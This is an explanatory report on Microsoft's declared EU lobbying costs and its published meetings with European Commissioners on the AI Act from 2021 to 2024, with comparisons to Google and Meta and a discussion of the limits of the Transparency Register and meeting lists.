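# Microsoft's declared EU lobbying spending and its European Commission meetings on AI, 2021–2024

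## How the EU records lobbying, and what was at stake in the AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU body that drafts legislation, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, then reworked the text, and it entered into force in August 2024. Microsoft had a large commercial interest in the wording because it sells AI services to businesses across Europe and was, in those years, the largest investor in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

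Two public records show some of Microsoft's EU lobbying. In the Transparency Register, a database that the EU institutions run together, Microsoft publishes its own estimate of what it spends each year on influencing EU policy. The Commission lists the meetings that its most senior people hold with companies and other outside organisations. Gaps in the rules behind both records limit what readers can learn from them.

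### The Transparency Register

Parliament and the Commission set up the register in 2011. Its current rules come from the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), which added the Council as a full partner and took effect that July, about ten weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The agreement covers whatever an outside organisation does to influence EU policy, legislation or decisions, including meetings, replies to consultations, position papers, draft amendments, public campaigns and commissioned research. It excludes legal advice on complying with existing law and answers to an EU institution's specific requests for facts or expertise, such as a company's reply to an official who asks how its models work.

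Registration is voluntary in principle and mandatory for key lobbying activities, according to three officials of the register's secretariat, Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025), in *Transparency in European Public Affairs*. The agreement's title is therefore only partly accurate in calling the register mandatory. For a company of Microsoft's size, the most important of these activities is meeting Commissioners and their cabinets (each Commissioner's personal team of political advisers), who may meet only registered organisations.

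A registered company lists the EU proposals it is trying to influence, the associations it belongs to and the consultancies it hires. It also estimates its lobbying staff in full-time equivalents (two half-time lobbyists count as one) and picks a range that contains its estimated lobbying costs for the last completed financial year. The ranges are €100,000 wide between €100,000 and €1 million, €250,000 wide up to €3 million, €500,000 wide up to €7 million and €1 million wide up to €10 million, with one open-ended range above that. Microsoft declared between €7,000,000 and €7,999,999 for July 2023 to June 2024. Spending in that range could rise by nearly €1 million without changing the declared range, or move into the next range by rising a few euros.

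The total already includes fees to consultancies, so adding the separately listed consultancy contracts would count them twice. The form does not break down costs by topic, so the share spent on AI cannot be determined from the register. Under the agreement, when a company's staff act exclusively on behalf of a trade association, their lobbying counts as the association's and appears under its name.

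A joint secretariat, staffed by all three institutions, checks new applications before they go live and a selection of existing entries. Registrants remain "ultimately responsible for the accuracy" of what they enter. Anyone may file a complaint, with evidence, within a year of the alleged breach. If the complaint mainly concerns inaccurate information and the company corrects its entry within 20 working days, the secretariat closes the case. The heaviest sanction is removal from the register, with a ban on returning for up to two years. Removal would hurt a company that wants to meet Commissioners, but it is unlikely for one that merely estimated its costs badly.

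### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's institutions, examined the register in its special report 05/2024. The audit focused on 2019 to 2022, a period that overlaps with the first half of the AI Act negotiations. It found that the register gives citizens useful information, but that weaknesses and gaps in that information make lobbying less transparent than the rules suggest.

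In those four years the secretariat checked an average of 34% of registrants a year. The institutions removed about 990 registrants a year, nearly all because they had failed a quality check or missed the compulsory annual update. Complaints and investigations led to only six removals and one ban on re-registering. The auditors found duplicate registrations, missing mandatory data, and inconsistent or incomplete financial information. The register's software flagged entries that looked doubtful, but the secretariat did not follow up on those warnings systematically. In 2022 it had the equivalent of ten full-time staff for more than 12,000 registrants.

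Enforcement is light because the register is based on an agreement between institutions, which is not legislation and cannot impose fines on lobbyists. Germany's lobbying register is based on a statute, and intentional violations can be fined up to €50,000. *Lobbying lawmakers EU audit reveals transparency blind spots*, the European Court of Auditors' press release for its audit, adds that the European Ombudsman had recently found maladministration by the EU register's secretariat for failing to carry out meaningful investigations.

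The auditors recommended that the secretariat check every registrant at least once every three years. With 12,000 entries, that means roughly 4,000 checks a year. Navarro and colleagues report that the secretariat met this pace in 2024, with 4,441 checks on existing registrations, but fell short in 2025, with just over 1,800 up to mid-November. It put far more effort into new applications that year, making over 6,000 checks.

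None of this is evidence that Microsoft's figure is wrong. The auditors compared register data with the Commission's payment records. This method can expose misreported EU grants but cannot test whether a company counted its lobbying costs properly. The declared sum is best taken as the company's own estimate, made under common rules. As far as the public record shows, no outsider has checked it against Microsoft's accounts.

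### The Commission's meeting lists

The lists of meetings began with two decisions that the European Commission adopted on the same day. The *Commission Decision of 25 November 2014 on the publication of information* (2014) applied to Commissioners and their cabinets, and a second decision (European Commission, 2014) applied to directors-general, who head the Commission's departments. From 1 December 2014, all of these officials had to publish the date, place, organisation and subject of each meeting within two weeks, along with the name of the Commissioner, adviser or director-general who attended. The entries did not include minutes, and named a company's representatives only if those people agreed.

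A subject line may run to a full sentence or to one word, and it gives a topic without the position that anybody took on it. Whole categories of contact also fell outside the lists in 2021–2024:

- **Lower-level officials.** The duty to publish stopped at directors-general. According to The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency*, it reached around 400 people. Directors, heads of unit and the policy officers under them were exempt, including those in DG CNECT, the department for digital policy that oversaw the drafting of the AI Act.
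- **Informal contact.** Spontaneous and purely social encounters did not count. Neither, as the European Court of Auditors noted, did one-to-one phone calls or emails, although videoconferences did.
- **Administrative procedures.** The decisions excluded encounters within a procedure that EU law establishes and that falls under the responsibility of the Commissioner or director-general concerned.

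The decisions exempt administrative procedures without naming competition or merger cases. Both are procedures established by EU law, and both fell under the Commissioner for competition, so the exemption appears to cover contacts within a case. MLex's *EU decisions on transparency of commission meetings* (2014) likewise summarised the texts as exempting investigations and administrative procedures. The EU's later note to the OECD, *Corporate Influence in Competition Policymaking* (2025), defends the distinction, drawing "a marked difference" between a company defending itself in a competition procedure and a company trying to shape policy. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes Microsoft's contacts with the Commission harder to study, because the company's takeover of the games company Activision Blizzard and its bundling of the Teams software both came under Commission scrutiny in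 2023. The list of meetings should include general discussions of competition in AI but may omit discussions of AI within a case.

The rules became much stricter on 1 January 2025. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082 of 4 December 2024 on transparency measures* extended the duty to all managers down to heads of unit, and *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081 of 4 December 2024 on transparency measures* renewed it for Commissioners and cabinets. Both require minutes that record the main points raised and the positions expressed. The exemption for administrative procedures remains, and officials without a management post still publish nothing.

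The change gives a rough idea of what the older lists missed. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?* puts the number of newly covered officials at about 1,100 and counts 5,813 published meetings since December 2024, against 2,183 in a similar stretch of the previous Commission's term. Officials may also have held more meetings, so the new rules may not explain the whole rise. The old rules would also have left out four of the seven meetings on Microsoft's list for January and February 2025, because those four involved only directors or heads of unit.

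### LobbyFacts and its duplicates

Most people who study these records use LobbyFacts instead of the two official websites. It combines the register and the Commission's meeting lists in one searchable database and, unlike the official register, keeps old versions of entries back to 2012. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, run the site. They use it to press for a legally binding register with effective sanctions, and they draw on the same data for their conclusions about Microsoft and other technology companies. Their stake in the argument does not make the copied figures unreliable, since anyone can check a recent entry against the official source. But the site reproduces any errors in the originals, as its operators acknowledge, and the copying has introduced another error.

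LobbyFacts' page *Microsoft Corporation* has a notice dated 1 July 2024 warning that some meetings appear twice. This probably happens because the Commission edits a detail after publishing a meeting, and the software stores the edited version as a new one. Two entries for Climate Commissioner Wopke Hoekstra on 17 January 2024 have identical subjects but give the place as "Davos" and "Davos, Switzerland". A third entry for the same day and town has a different subject, and the page doesn't show whether it was a separate conversation.

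Group events also inflate the count. A discussion of disinformation on 16 June 2022 appears once under Thierry Breton and once under his colleague Věra Jourová, apparently for a single gathering with several companies. The page's total of 221 therefore overstates the number of separate meetings. It also covers more than ten years and subjects from energy to child protection, so a usable count requires checking each entry for duplication, date and subject.

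### Breton and Vestager

Two members of the Commission matter most here. Thierry Breton was Commissioner for the internal market from 2019 until he resigned in September 2024, and he oversaw DG CNECT, the department that wrote the AI Act. Margrethe Vestager, an Executive Vice-President, coordinated digital policy across the Commission under the title "A Europe Fit for the Digital Age". She was also in charge of competition, which covered antitrust cases and mergers, so she could investigate the companies that digital policy affected.

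Vestager's double role makes her meetings harder to interpret, because a published meeting about AI could concern the new law, the state of competition, or both. She also stepped aside in September 2023 to seek the presidency of the European Investment Bank and returned only in December. Foo (2024) reported in *EU antitrust chief to meet big tech bosses* that she was back at work after the bid failed. She was away for most of the final negotiations on the AI Act, so any lack of meetings in those months does not reflect Microsoft's interest in her.

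### Makers or deployers: the dispute over general-purpose AI

The proposal that Vestager and Breton presented in April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended use. Software for screening job applicants counted as high-risk, for example, and the company that put it on the market had to manage its risks, document it and test it. General-purpose AI fits this scheme badly because the same language model can draft an email, write code or rank job candidates, and its maker may not know which use a customer intends.

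If a recruitment firm builds a screening tool on a model rented from a large technology company, the firm bears any legal duties that follow the use. If duties also attach to the model, its maker has to test and document it before it has any customers. The argument for placing duties on deployers, the firms that put a model to work, is that risk depends on the setting. Deployers know who is affected, and most uses of a language model are harmless. The argument against is that a bias in the model passes into every product built on it, and deployers would be responsible for correcting it even though they cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. The choice depends largely on where one expects serious faults to arise. Microsoft had interests on both sides, since it supplied models to other businesses and built OpenAI's models into its own products, but a rule based only on use would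 have moved many obligations from suppliers to their customers.

Corporate Europe Observatory saw the dispute as a contest over who would escape regulation. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, the group described "a fierce Big Tech lobbying offensive" against bringing general-purpose AI into the Act, and concluded that it had worked because both Parliament and the Council had postponed the question. The group reached that judgement before June 2023, when Parliament voted to put duties directly on the makers of "foundation models", then the term for the models behind chatbots. The final text, settled in trilogue, the closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission, also kept duties on makers.

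| Date | Step | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific duties for makers |
| December 2022 | Council position | Duties foreseen, details left to a later Commission act |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Direct duties for makers of foundation models |
| December 2023 | Deal in trilogue | Duties for makers, heavier for models posing "systemic risk" |
| August 2024 | Entry into force | Makers' duties to apply from August 2025 |

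As of late 2026, the duties on makers of general-purpose AI are in effect and the Commission can enforce them. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them.

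## What Microsoft declared, compared with Google and Meta

Microsoft's declared lobbying costs rose from at least €5 million a year to at least €7 million while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. Meta declared more than Microsoft throughout. Google declared the most of the three at the start of the period, but Meta had overtaken it by 2023.

The table lists declarations by the year each company's financial year ended. "Gap" marks a year whose range is not established; the company may still have declared spending for that year.

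| Year ending in | Microsoft | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| 2022 | €5.0–5.49 million (probably July 2021 to June 2022) | €5.5–5.99 million (2021 or 2022) | €8.0–8.99 million (probably January to December 2022) |
| 2023 | Gap | Gap | €9.0–9.99 million (January to December 2023) |
| 2024 | €7.0–7.99 million (July 2023 to June 2024) | Gap | €10 million or more (probably January to December 2024) |

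Only two cells, Microsoft's for 2024 and Meta's for 2023, come directly from register entries. LobbyFacts preserves the Microsoft entry, and the Meta entry is from its *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and its various subsidiaries*. The other cells are reconstructed from single figures that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated. Meta's €8 million appears in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023). The figures for Google (€5.5 million) and Microsoft (€5 million) come from The Next Web's article on the same analysis, *Tech companies spend €113M per year on lobbying EU policies* (2023). Meta's €10 million comes from the groups' October 2025 study, which Kroet reported in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*.

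The ranges in those cells are more certain than the years. The groups used the bottom of each range, so each figure identifies its range, but companies update their entries at different times. Meta had posted its 2023 costs by May 2024, so its figure in September 2023 was probably for 2022. Google has been slower to update. In September 2020, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech Lobbying* (2020) had to compare Google's 2018 costs with the other companies' 2019 costs.

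*The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021) provides the best baseline for the years before the AI Act. Its data, taken from the register between April and June 2021, put declared spending at €5.75 million for Google, €5.5 million for Facebook and €5.25 million for Microsoft, though some declarations were one or two years old. The most recent figures, in LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), show Microsoft still at €7 million in May 2026 and Meta at €10 million or more, while Google had added €1 million in a year.

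### How ranges become growth rates

The campaign groups have converted spending ranges to single figures in the same way each time. In 2021, Bank and colleagues used the lower limit of every range except the smallest, €0 to €9,999, for which they used the midpoint. Corporate Europe Observatory did the same in 2023, and a news article on the 2025 study, *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, describes the same conservative method. Microsoft's figure in the groups' February 2025 ranking, which Soler reported in *Big tech, banking, energy*, is consistent with this method. Its range of €7.0–7.99 million became €7 million, not the midpoint of €7.5 million.

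Even so, the 2021 and 2023 figures are not directly comparable, because the ranges changed. Large budgets used to fall into narrower ranges, such as the €4.25–4.50 million Google declaration that PYMNTS reported in 2016. The 2021 figures of €5.25 million for Microsoft and €5.75 million for Google must be lower limits on that older scale, because no current range starts at either amount. A company that spent a steady €5.3 million would have gone from €5.25 million in the 2021 study to €5 million in the 2023 one. The apparent cuts of 5% by Microsoft and 4% by Google may therefore come entirely from the change in ranges.

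For the later rise, the choice of method matters more. Microsoft went from the €5.0–5.49 million range to the €7.0–7.99 million range, and the growth rate depends on which point in each range an analyst picks:

| Method | Earlier figure | Later figure | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit both times | €5.0 million | €7.0 million | 40% |
| Midpoint both times | €5.25 million | €7.5 million | 43% |
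| Midpoint, then lower limit | €5.25 million | €7.0 million | 33% |
| Lower limit, then midpoint | €5.0 million | €7.5 million | 50% |

Using one method consistently gives an increase close to 40%, but the declared ranges are consistent with any real increase between about 27% and 60%. The result also depends on the starting year. LobbyControl reports a 40% increase for Microsoft since 2020, which implies a starting figure of €5 million. The increase to €7 million is 33% if measured from the €5.25 million in the 2021 study.

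Meta is already in the EU register's top range, which has no upper limit, so its spending could double without changing its declared range. Germany's register uses much narrower ranges. Microsoft declared between €1,660,001 and €1,670,000 there for July 2024 to June 2025, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). That €10,000 range is a hundredth as wide as Microsoft's EU range.

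### Inside Microsoft's €7 million

Microsoft's entry for July 2023 to June 2024 covers the months in which negotiators settled the AI Act. The company declared 15 lobbyists, of whom 13 spent half their working time on lobbying and two spent a tenth, for a total of 6.7 full-time equivalents (FTE). Seven people held passes to the European Parliament. In 2021, Bank and colleagues counted 7.5 FTE for Microsoft, so its declared staff fell slightly while its declared costs rose.

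The costs come to more than €1 million per FTE, probably far more than the declared lobbyists' salaries. Part of the difference went to five outside firms. Burson Cohn & Wolfe received the most, at €600,000–€699,999. The law firm Covington & Burling and the consultancies Rud Pedersen and Hanbury each received €200,000–€299,999, and APCO received €100,000–€199,999.

The lower limits add up to €1.3 million and the upper limits to just under €1.8 million. Consultancies therefore received at least 16% of Microsoft's total (€1.3 million out of nearly €8 million) and at most 26% (€1.8 million out of €7 million). These shares are similar to Meta's and Google's. Meta's 14 consultancies received between €1.17 million and €1.86 million in 2023, about 12% to 21% of its total. Google spent €1.28 million on 12 consultancies in the period that Bank and colleagues studied, almost a quarter of its lobbying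 budget at the time.

That leaves between €5.2 million and €6.7 million, which Microsoft does not break down. In a note to its entry, Microsoft says it took "a broad view" of what to count. It included staff outside Brussels to the extent that they dealt with EU institutions, as well as replies to Commission consultations, white papers, blogs, media work, conferences and sponsorships. It also included fees to consultancies, law firms and trade associations for advocacy on its behalf. A company that counted only its Brussels office and its consultants would report a much lower figure for the same activity.

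Microsoft was less inclusive when it counted people. It left out executives, occasional experts and other employees who spent only a negligible share of their time on lobbying. Brad Smith, the company's president, could therefore fly to Brussels to meet a Commissioner without being counted among the 15. This matters because a short conversation with a senior executive or technical expert may influence a law like the AI Act more than weeks of routine contact. Microsoft's note about staff does not make clear whether the €7 million includes the cost of such visits.

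### Associations and think tanks

Microsoft also listed nearly 50 memberships, partnerships and sponsorships, without giving an amount for any of them. They range from the employers' federation BusinessEurope to Water Europe. Several have a clear connection to AI policy:

- **DigitalEurope** is the main European association of the digital industry, and counts Google and Meta among its members too. During the debate on the AI Act it warned that the EU risked falling further behind the United States and China, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, an analysis by a Dutch group that researches multinational companies.
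- **BSA**, the Business Software Alliance, represents software companies and has its headquarters in the United States. It declared lobbying costs of at least €500,000 in the 2021 data.
- **Allied for Startups** presents itself as a voice for young companies. SOMO names Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft among its funders and treats it as a case of large companies speaking through small ones. The association denies that its sponsors influence its positions.
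- **CEPS, CERRE and Bruegel** are Brussels think tanks that publish on digital regulation. Meta listed all three as well.

These ties gave Microsoft a channel for its views, but membership alone cannot establish that the company wrote or approved an association's position on AI. DigitalEurope has to find positions that many companies can accept, and a think tank may publish work that its funders dislike. The lists also omit some connections. Meta's list includes the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that estimated the AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years. The center is missing from Microsoft's list, although SOMO names Microsoft as a supporter of the center's American parent organisation, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation.

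Microsoft's declared spending includes the fees it pays associations for advocacy, and the associations also declare their own lobbying costs. Adding Microsoft's €7 million to DigitalEurope's budget would therefore count some of the same money twice.

### Why the companies compare only roughly

Microsoft's financial year starts in July and Meta's in January. The two register entries in the table overlap for only six months, from July to December 2023. If both companies had increased their spending sharply in early 2024, the increase would appear in Microsoft's figure but not in Meta's.

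The companies also appear to define lobbying differently. Meta declared 41 people for 2023, equal to 18.45 FTE, nearly three times Microsoft's total. Its declared costs were about €500,000 per FTE, half as much as Microsoft's. Meta may employ more lobbyists and pay for fewer events, or Microsoft may count more kinds of activity as lobbying and fewer of its employees as lobbyists. The entries do not show which explanation is right, because Meta left blank the field in which Microsoft explained its accounting.

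Meta and Microsoft may also have used different thresholds for counting staff. Meta excluded anyone who spent 5% or less of their time on lobbying, while Microsoft gave no percentage. According to Meta's note, its staff figures are for the 2022 financial year, but the costs beside them are for 2023, so any figure for Meta's costs per FTE mixes two years.

All three companies' figures may miss lobbying in national capitals. Bank and colleagues point out that declarations often leave out attempts to influence member states' governments on EU matters. This is a serious omission for the AI Act, because those governments negotiated the Council's position. Microsoft may have spent some of the €1.66 million it later declared in Germany on lobbying over EU laws, but that sum also covers lobbying over German laws, and adding it to the EU figure could count some work twice.

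Some declarations are also wrong. LobbyControl reports that, after a complaint from the two campaign groups, the register's secretariat found that nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported their spending. Nestlé alone added €850,000 to its declared spending. But the corrections that followed the complaint took far more off declared budgets (€23.1 million) than they added (€2.45 million). Lobbies evidently over-report as well as under-report, so there is no general rule for adjusting Microsoft's figure up or down.

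Meta declared more than Microsoft, and the wide ranges alone cannot explain the gap. Given these limits, however, the entries do not show precisely how much more Meta spent on comparable activity.

### No figure for AI

The register does not split costs by topic, so it cannot show what share of Microsoft's budget went to the AI Act. Microsoft put artificial intelligence first in its list of EU policy interests, but the list has 26 items, including taxation, energy, health and telecoms, and the order has no stated meaning. Nothing suggests that the company spent as much on the circular economy as on AI, so an equal split, at about €300,000 per item, would not be a useful estimate of its AI spending.

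The activities Microsoft listed do not help much either. Of the 24 events, sponsorships and similar activities it named for the year, at least six were about cybersecurity and none had AI in its title. But speakers at a general event such as Masters of Digital may well have discussed the AI Act, and much of the work on a law consists of meetings and draft amendments that would not appear in a list of events.

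Timing is weak evidence as well. The rise to €7 million coincided with the last stage of the AI Act, but also with the first obligations under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and with the Commission's scrutiny of Activision Blizzard and Teams. Microsoft's declared range stayed at €7 million after the AI Act became law. By 2026 the company was also pressing for faster permits for data centres, which it called a "strategic priority" in an email to the Commission cited by LobbyControl. The subjects of its lobbying can therefore change while the declared total stays the same.

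## Microsoft's recorded meetings with Breton, Vestager and their cabinets

Microsoft had 15 published meetings with the two Commissioners or their cabinets from 2021 to 2024, eight on Vestager's side and seven on Breton's. The subject lines of four meetings name artificial intelligence or language models. Vestager attended two of those four and Breton attended none. None of the four took place from May to December 2023, when Parliament settled its position on the AI Act and trilogue negotiators reached agreement on it.

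In the table, bold marks the AI-labelled meetings, and "group" marks events that other organisations also attended.

| Date | Side | Subject line | Attending for the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2021 | Breton | **Discussions on cloud, platforms and AI regulation** | Valere Moutarlier, Agnieszka Skonieczna, Filomena Chirico |
| 28 May 2021 | Vestager | Data privacy | Werner Stengg |
| 14 June 2021 | Vestager | Digital taxation | Alina-Stefania Ujupan |
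| 15 March 2022 | Breton | Microsoft approach to Europe's digital plans | Moutarlier, Chirico |
| 17 March 2022 | Vestager | Digital policies | Vestager, Stengg |
| 18 May 2022 | Vestager | Digital policies | Vestager, Stengg, Penelope Papandropoulos |
| 16 June 2022 | Breton | Disinformation (group) | Breton, Chirico |
| 6 September 2022 | Breton | Green Digital Coalition, sustainable digitalisation (group) | Breton |
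| 2 March 2023 | Vestager | **Artificial Intelligence act** | Stengg |
| 20 April 2023 | Vestager | G7 | Stengg, Alejandro Cainzos |
| 26 April 2023 | Breton | DMA | Eleonora Ocello |
| 28 April 2023 | Vestager | **Large language models and search** | Vestager, Stengg, Michele Piergiovanni, Liliane Giardino-Karlinger |
| 16 November 2023 | Breton | DMA | Ocello |
| 10 January 2024 | Breton | DMA (group) | Ocello |
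| 4 June 2024 | Vestager | **Competition in AI and wider tech sector** | Vestager |

The table is based on LobbyFacts. Later requests to the Commission for documents cite the same dates for four of Vestager's eight meetings. Holder's *Meeting with Microsoft and Executive VP Vestager on Digital Policies* (2022), for example, names both 2022 meetings with the same subject line. LobbyFacts is the only source for the entries on Breton and his cabinet.

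LobbyFacts has an eighth entry for Breton, but it duplicates the meeting of 6 September 2022, which is listed once with its real subject and once with "Will follow".

### Two cabinets, two kinds of contact

Breton's cabinet held its one AI-labelled meeting with Microsoft about five weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and the agenda also included cloud services and platforms. The cabinet's three meetings with the company from 2023 onwards all concerned the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and the same adviser attended each. Microsoft had its own reasons to discuss that law, since the Commission designated it a "gatekeeper" under the DMA in September 2023. The meeting of 16 November 2023 fell in the last weeks of the AI Act negotiations, but nothing in its subject line connects it with them. Breton met Microsoft in person only twice, both times at group events on other subjects.

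Vestager and her cabinet had more contact with Microsoft on AI than Breton and his cabinet did. Her adviser Werner Stengg attended six of the eight meetings, including the only one whose subject line mentions the AI Act, and Vestager attended four.

Vestager and her cabinet have no listed meeting with Microsoft for 13 months after 28 April 2023. Vestager's absence from September to December explains only part of that gap, because her advisers could still have met the company. Microsoft may have turned to Parliament and the member states, which were then deciding the text, or to Commission officials too junior to appear in the published lists.

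The number of meetings also depends on which years are counted. In 2020, while the Commission was preparing its proposal, Microsoft had five AI-labelled meetings across the Commission. One was with Stengg that September, to follow up on the Commission's white paper on AI, the policy document that preceded the law. Microsoft had none in 2022, when the Council was working out its position on general-purpose AI, and five again in 2023.

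### What the released documents add

EU law lets the public request Commission documents. Many requesters use AsktheEU, a website that publishes each request with its reply. The files include minutes, emails and the briefings that officials write before a meeting. For several of Microsoft's meetings, the only evidence below is file titles, which can show what officials prepared for but not what anyone said.

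On 26 April 2021, days after the Commission published its proposal, Microsoft emailed to ask for a meeting, according to an exchange obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory. The company wanted to discuss "the right balance on the regulatory front" and how the law would position Europe relative to the United States and China, where it said AI was less regulated and investment was soaring. It also asked which benefits of AI the regulation would help to bring about. The questions imply that Microsoft thought the proposal focused too much on risk, but the company does not ask for changes to any particular article in the quoted passages.

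Corporate Europe Observatory does not name the official who received the email. The email may have led to the meeting with Breton's cabinet on 28 May, or to one on 9 July with Roberto Viola, the director-general of DG CNECT, the department that had drafted the AI Act. The Commission listed the Viola meeting as "Ongoing digital files", so a search for AI would miss it. But the minutes record a discussion of "the EU and US position on the draft AI regulation", including its possible impact on start-ups and small businesses.

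Corporate Europe Observatory takes these minutes as proof that Microsoft used small businesses as an argument against the law. This is plausible, because industry groups often made the same argument. But the sentence it quotes records the discussion without attributing the point about small businesses to either side.

The subject line for the 18 May 2022 meeting, "Digital policies", is similarly vague. The files released to the campaign group Global Witness, in Palstra's *Access to documents request* (2022), include a briefing titled "Microsoft AI". The other titles cover cloud computing, cybersecurity, the Digital Services Act, legislation on child sexual abuse and "RRF", probably the EU's Recovery and Resilience Facility. Vestager's staff evidently expected AI to be one of at least six topics.

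Vestager met Microsoft for the AI briefing on 18 May 2022. Council minutes dated the previous day, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, come from the debate over a French proposal to bring general-purpose AI into the Act. The minutes of Vestager's meeting are among the released files, but their title alone doesn't show whether the French proposal came up. Holder also requested documents from the March 2022 meeting, which had the same subject line, but the request page shows no reply after the Commission's extended deadline of 7 July 2022.

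Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* quotes the clearest statement of Microsoft's position, from the minutes of a March 2023 meeting with the Commission. Microsoft called for rules that focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", which would have left most duties to deployers. The question was still open, and that month Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk.

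The minutes probably record Stengg's meeting of 2 March, the only Microsoft meeting on the Commission's lists for that month. Its subject line names the AI Act. But *Byte by byte* does not identify the officials, and the Commission did not publish meetings below the rank of director-general, so the minutes could be of an unlisted meeting. In May 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory had requested records of every AI Act meeting that three DG CNECT units had held with outside organisations since January (Vranken, *Meetings on the AI Act*, 2023). Officials were still working on their reply as the extended deadline of 10 November approached, and the group published *Byte by byte* that same month, which left little time for the minutes to come from that request.

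Henning's *Documents related to several meetings 05.-28.04* (2023) yielded two files on the April 2023 meeting about language models and search, an email arranging the meeting and the minutes. The email's title contains the phrase "Large Language Models and Search", so the subject the Commission recorded matches what the participants had planned. The phrase could refer to a discussion of competition between search engines or of the AI Act, and the titles don't show which. Stengg's "G7" meeting eight days earlier could also have touched on AI, since the G7's digital ministers discussed it in Japan at the end of the month.

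Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, met Vestager on 4 June 2024. Three parts of the Commission released files in response to Gennet's *Vestager and tech, AI* (2024). Judging by their titles, the files include a DG CNECT briefing on AI, a steering brief (a short note on what the Commissioner should aim for) and a Microsoft blog post on its "AI Access Principles", its published commitments on giving developers access to its AI services. Another note concerned an investigation by the EU's data protection supervisor into the Commission's licence agreement with Microsoft. No title mentions minutes of the meeting, although the same release contains "takeaways" from Vestager's meeting with OpenAI in January.

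This meeting came too late to affect the text of the AI Act, which Parliament and the Council had already approved. Its subject line suggests that the main topic was more likely competition. Later that month Vestager announced renewed scrutiny of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*. The Commission had earlier dropped a review under merger rules after concluding that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI.

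The documents show that a count of AI-labelled meetings understates contact about AI. At least one meeting with a vague subject line included a discussion of the AI Act, and officials prepared an AI briefing for another. Such a count can also include meetings that were probably not about legislation. Microsoft's list has, for example, a March 2021 videoconference with Commissioner Věra Jourová on "Czech women in AI - monthly clinic".

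### AI meetings with other Commissioners

Counting that videoconference, Microsoft had seven AI-labelled meetings with other Commissioners or their cabinets in 2021–2024, more than with Breton, Vestager and their cabinets combined. Four were with Jourová, who was responsible for values and transparency, or her cabinet. The three in 2024 took place in the months before and during the European elections, and two of their subject lines mention elections.

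Advisers to Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner, met Microsoft in May 2023 to discuss "Data protection and AI" and on 2 August 2023 to discuss "Artificial intelligence". The request in Henning's *Documents related to 02.08.2023 meeting with Microsoft & Google* (2023) shows that Google also took part in the August meeting. That meeting, held during the trilogue, was Microsoft's last AI-labelled meeting of the year. The remaining meeting was with Johannes Hahn, the commissioner for budget and administration, on 29 June 2023, and its subject line listed AI alongside cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy and the public sector.

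### How Google and Meta compare

LobbyFacts lists 222 meetings in total for Meta and 221 for Microsoft. Transparency International EU's *Deep pockets open doors* (2024) counts more than 30,000 published meetings since 2014, so each company accounts for less than 1% of them.

The companies differ more clearly in their AI meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google had ten with Commissioners and their cabinets in 2023, the most of any organisation. Microsoft had five that year, counting every meeting whose subject line names AI or language models. The Observatory may have used a slightly different rule, and its count for Google stops before the end of the year. The cut-off doesn't affect Microsoft's count, because Microsoft had no AI-labelled meeting after August.

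Google also met more senior people about AI. On 24 May 2023 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met Breton and announced a voluntary "AI Pact", under which companies would follow some rules before the AI Act applied. Henning's *Documents related to 24.05.2023 meeting with Google* (2023) lists the titles of a briefing, an official's report of the meeting and a follow-up email from Google. Vestager met Google the same day, and Corporate Europe Observatory included that meeting in its request for AI Act records, Vranken's *Meetings on the AI Act - Commissioner Vestager* (2023). Duffy's *Věra Jourová meeting with Google 2023-05-29* records that Jourová met the company five days later.

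Microsoft's president visited the Commission about a month after Pichai, according to *Byte by byte*. Hahn is the only Commissioner on Microsoft's list of meetings for June or July 2023, so his meeting with the company on 29 June was probably part of that visit. Hahn's portfolio included the Commission's administration, which buys software, but not the AI Act.

Vestager travelled to California in January 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that she planned to meet Pichai, the heads of Apple and Nvidia, and two OpenAI executives there. Microsoft has no listed meeting with her that month, possibly because its headquarters are near Seattle. Its partner OpenAI met her on that trip and had met her cabinet in March 2023, but those meetings are listed under OpenAI's name and do not count towards Microsoft's total.

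Meta's known contacts are fewer and mostly with advisers. Facebook, as the company was then called, met Breton's cabinet on 11 October 2021. According to minutes obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, the company said it was "in touch with" member states and members of Parliament about the AI Act. Vestager's cabinet met Meta on 7 June 2023 and Google on 26 June, and both meetings appear in Vranken's *Vestager cabinet meetings on AI Act* (2023), another request for AI Act records. Meta's lobbyist Aura Salla had moved to the company from the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory found an email titled "MEETING agreed between Aura Salla and WS"; WS are the initials of Werner Stengg.

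The next table compares the companies' known meetings. Microsoft's dates come from its full list, but Google's and Meta's come mainly from document requests, so the table may omit some of their meetings. The October 2021 meeting is included because of its minutes, regardless of its subject line.

| AI meetings | Microsoft | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Commissioners and cabinets, 2023 | 5 | 10 | At least 1 |
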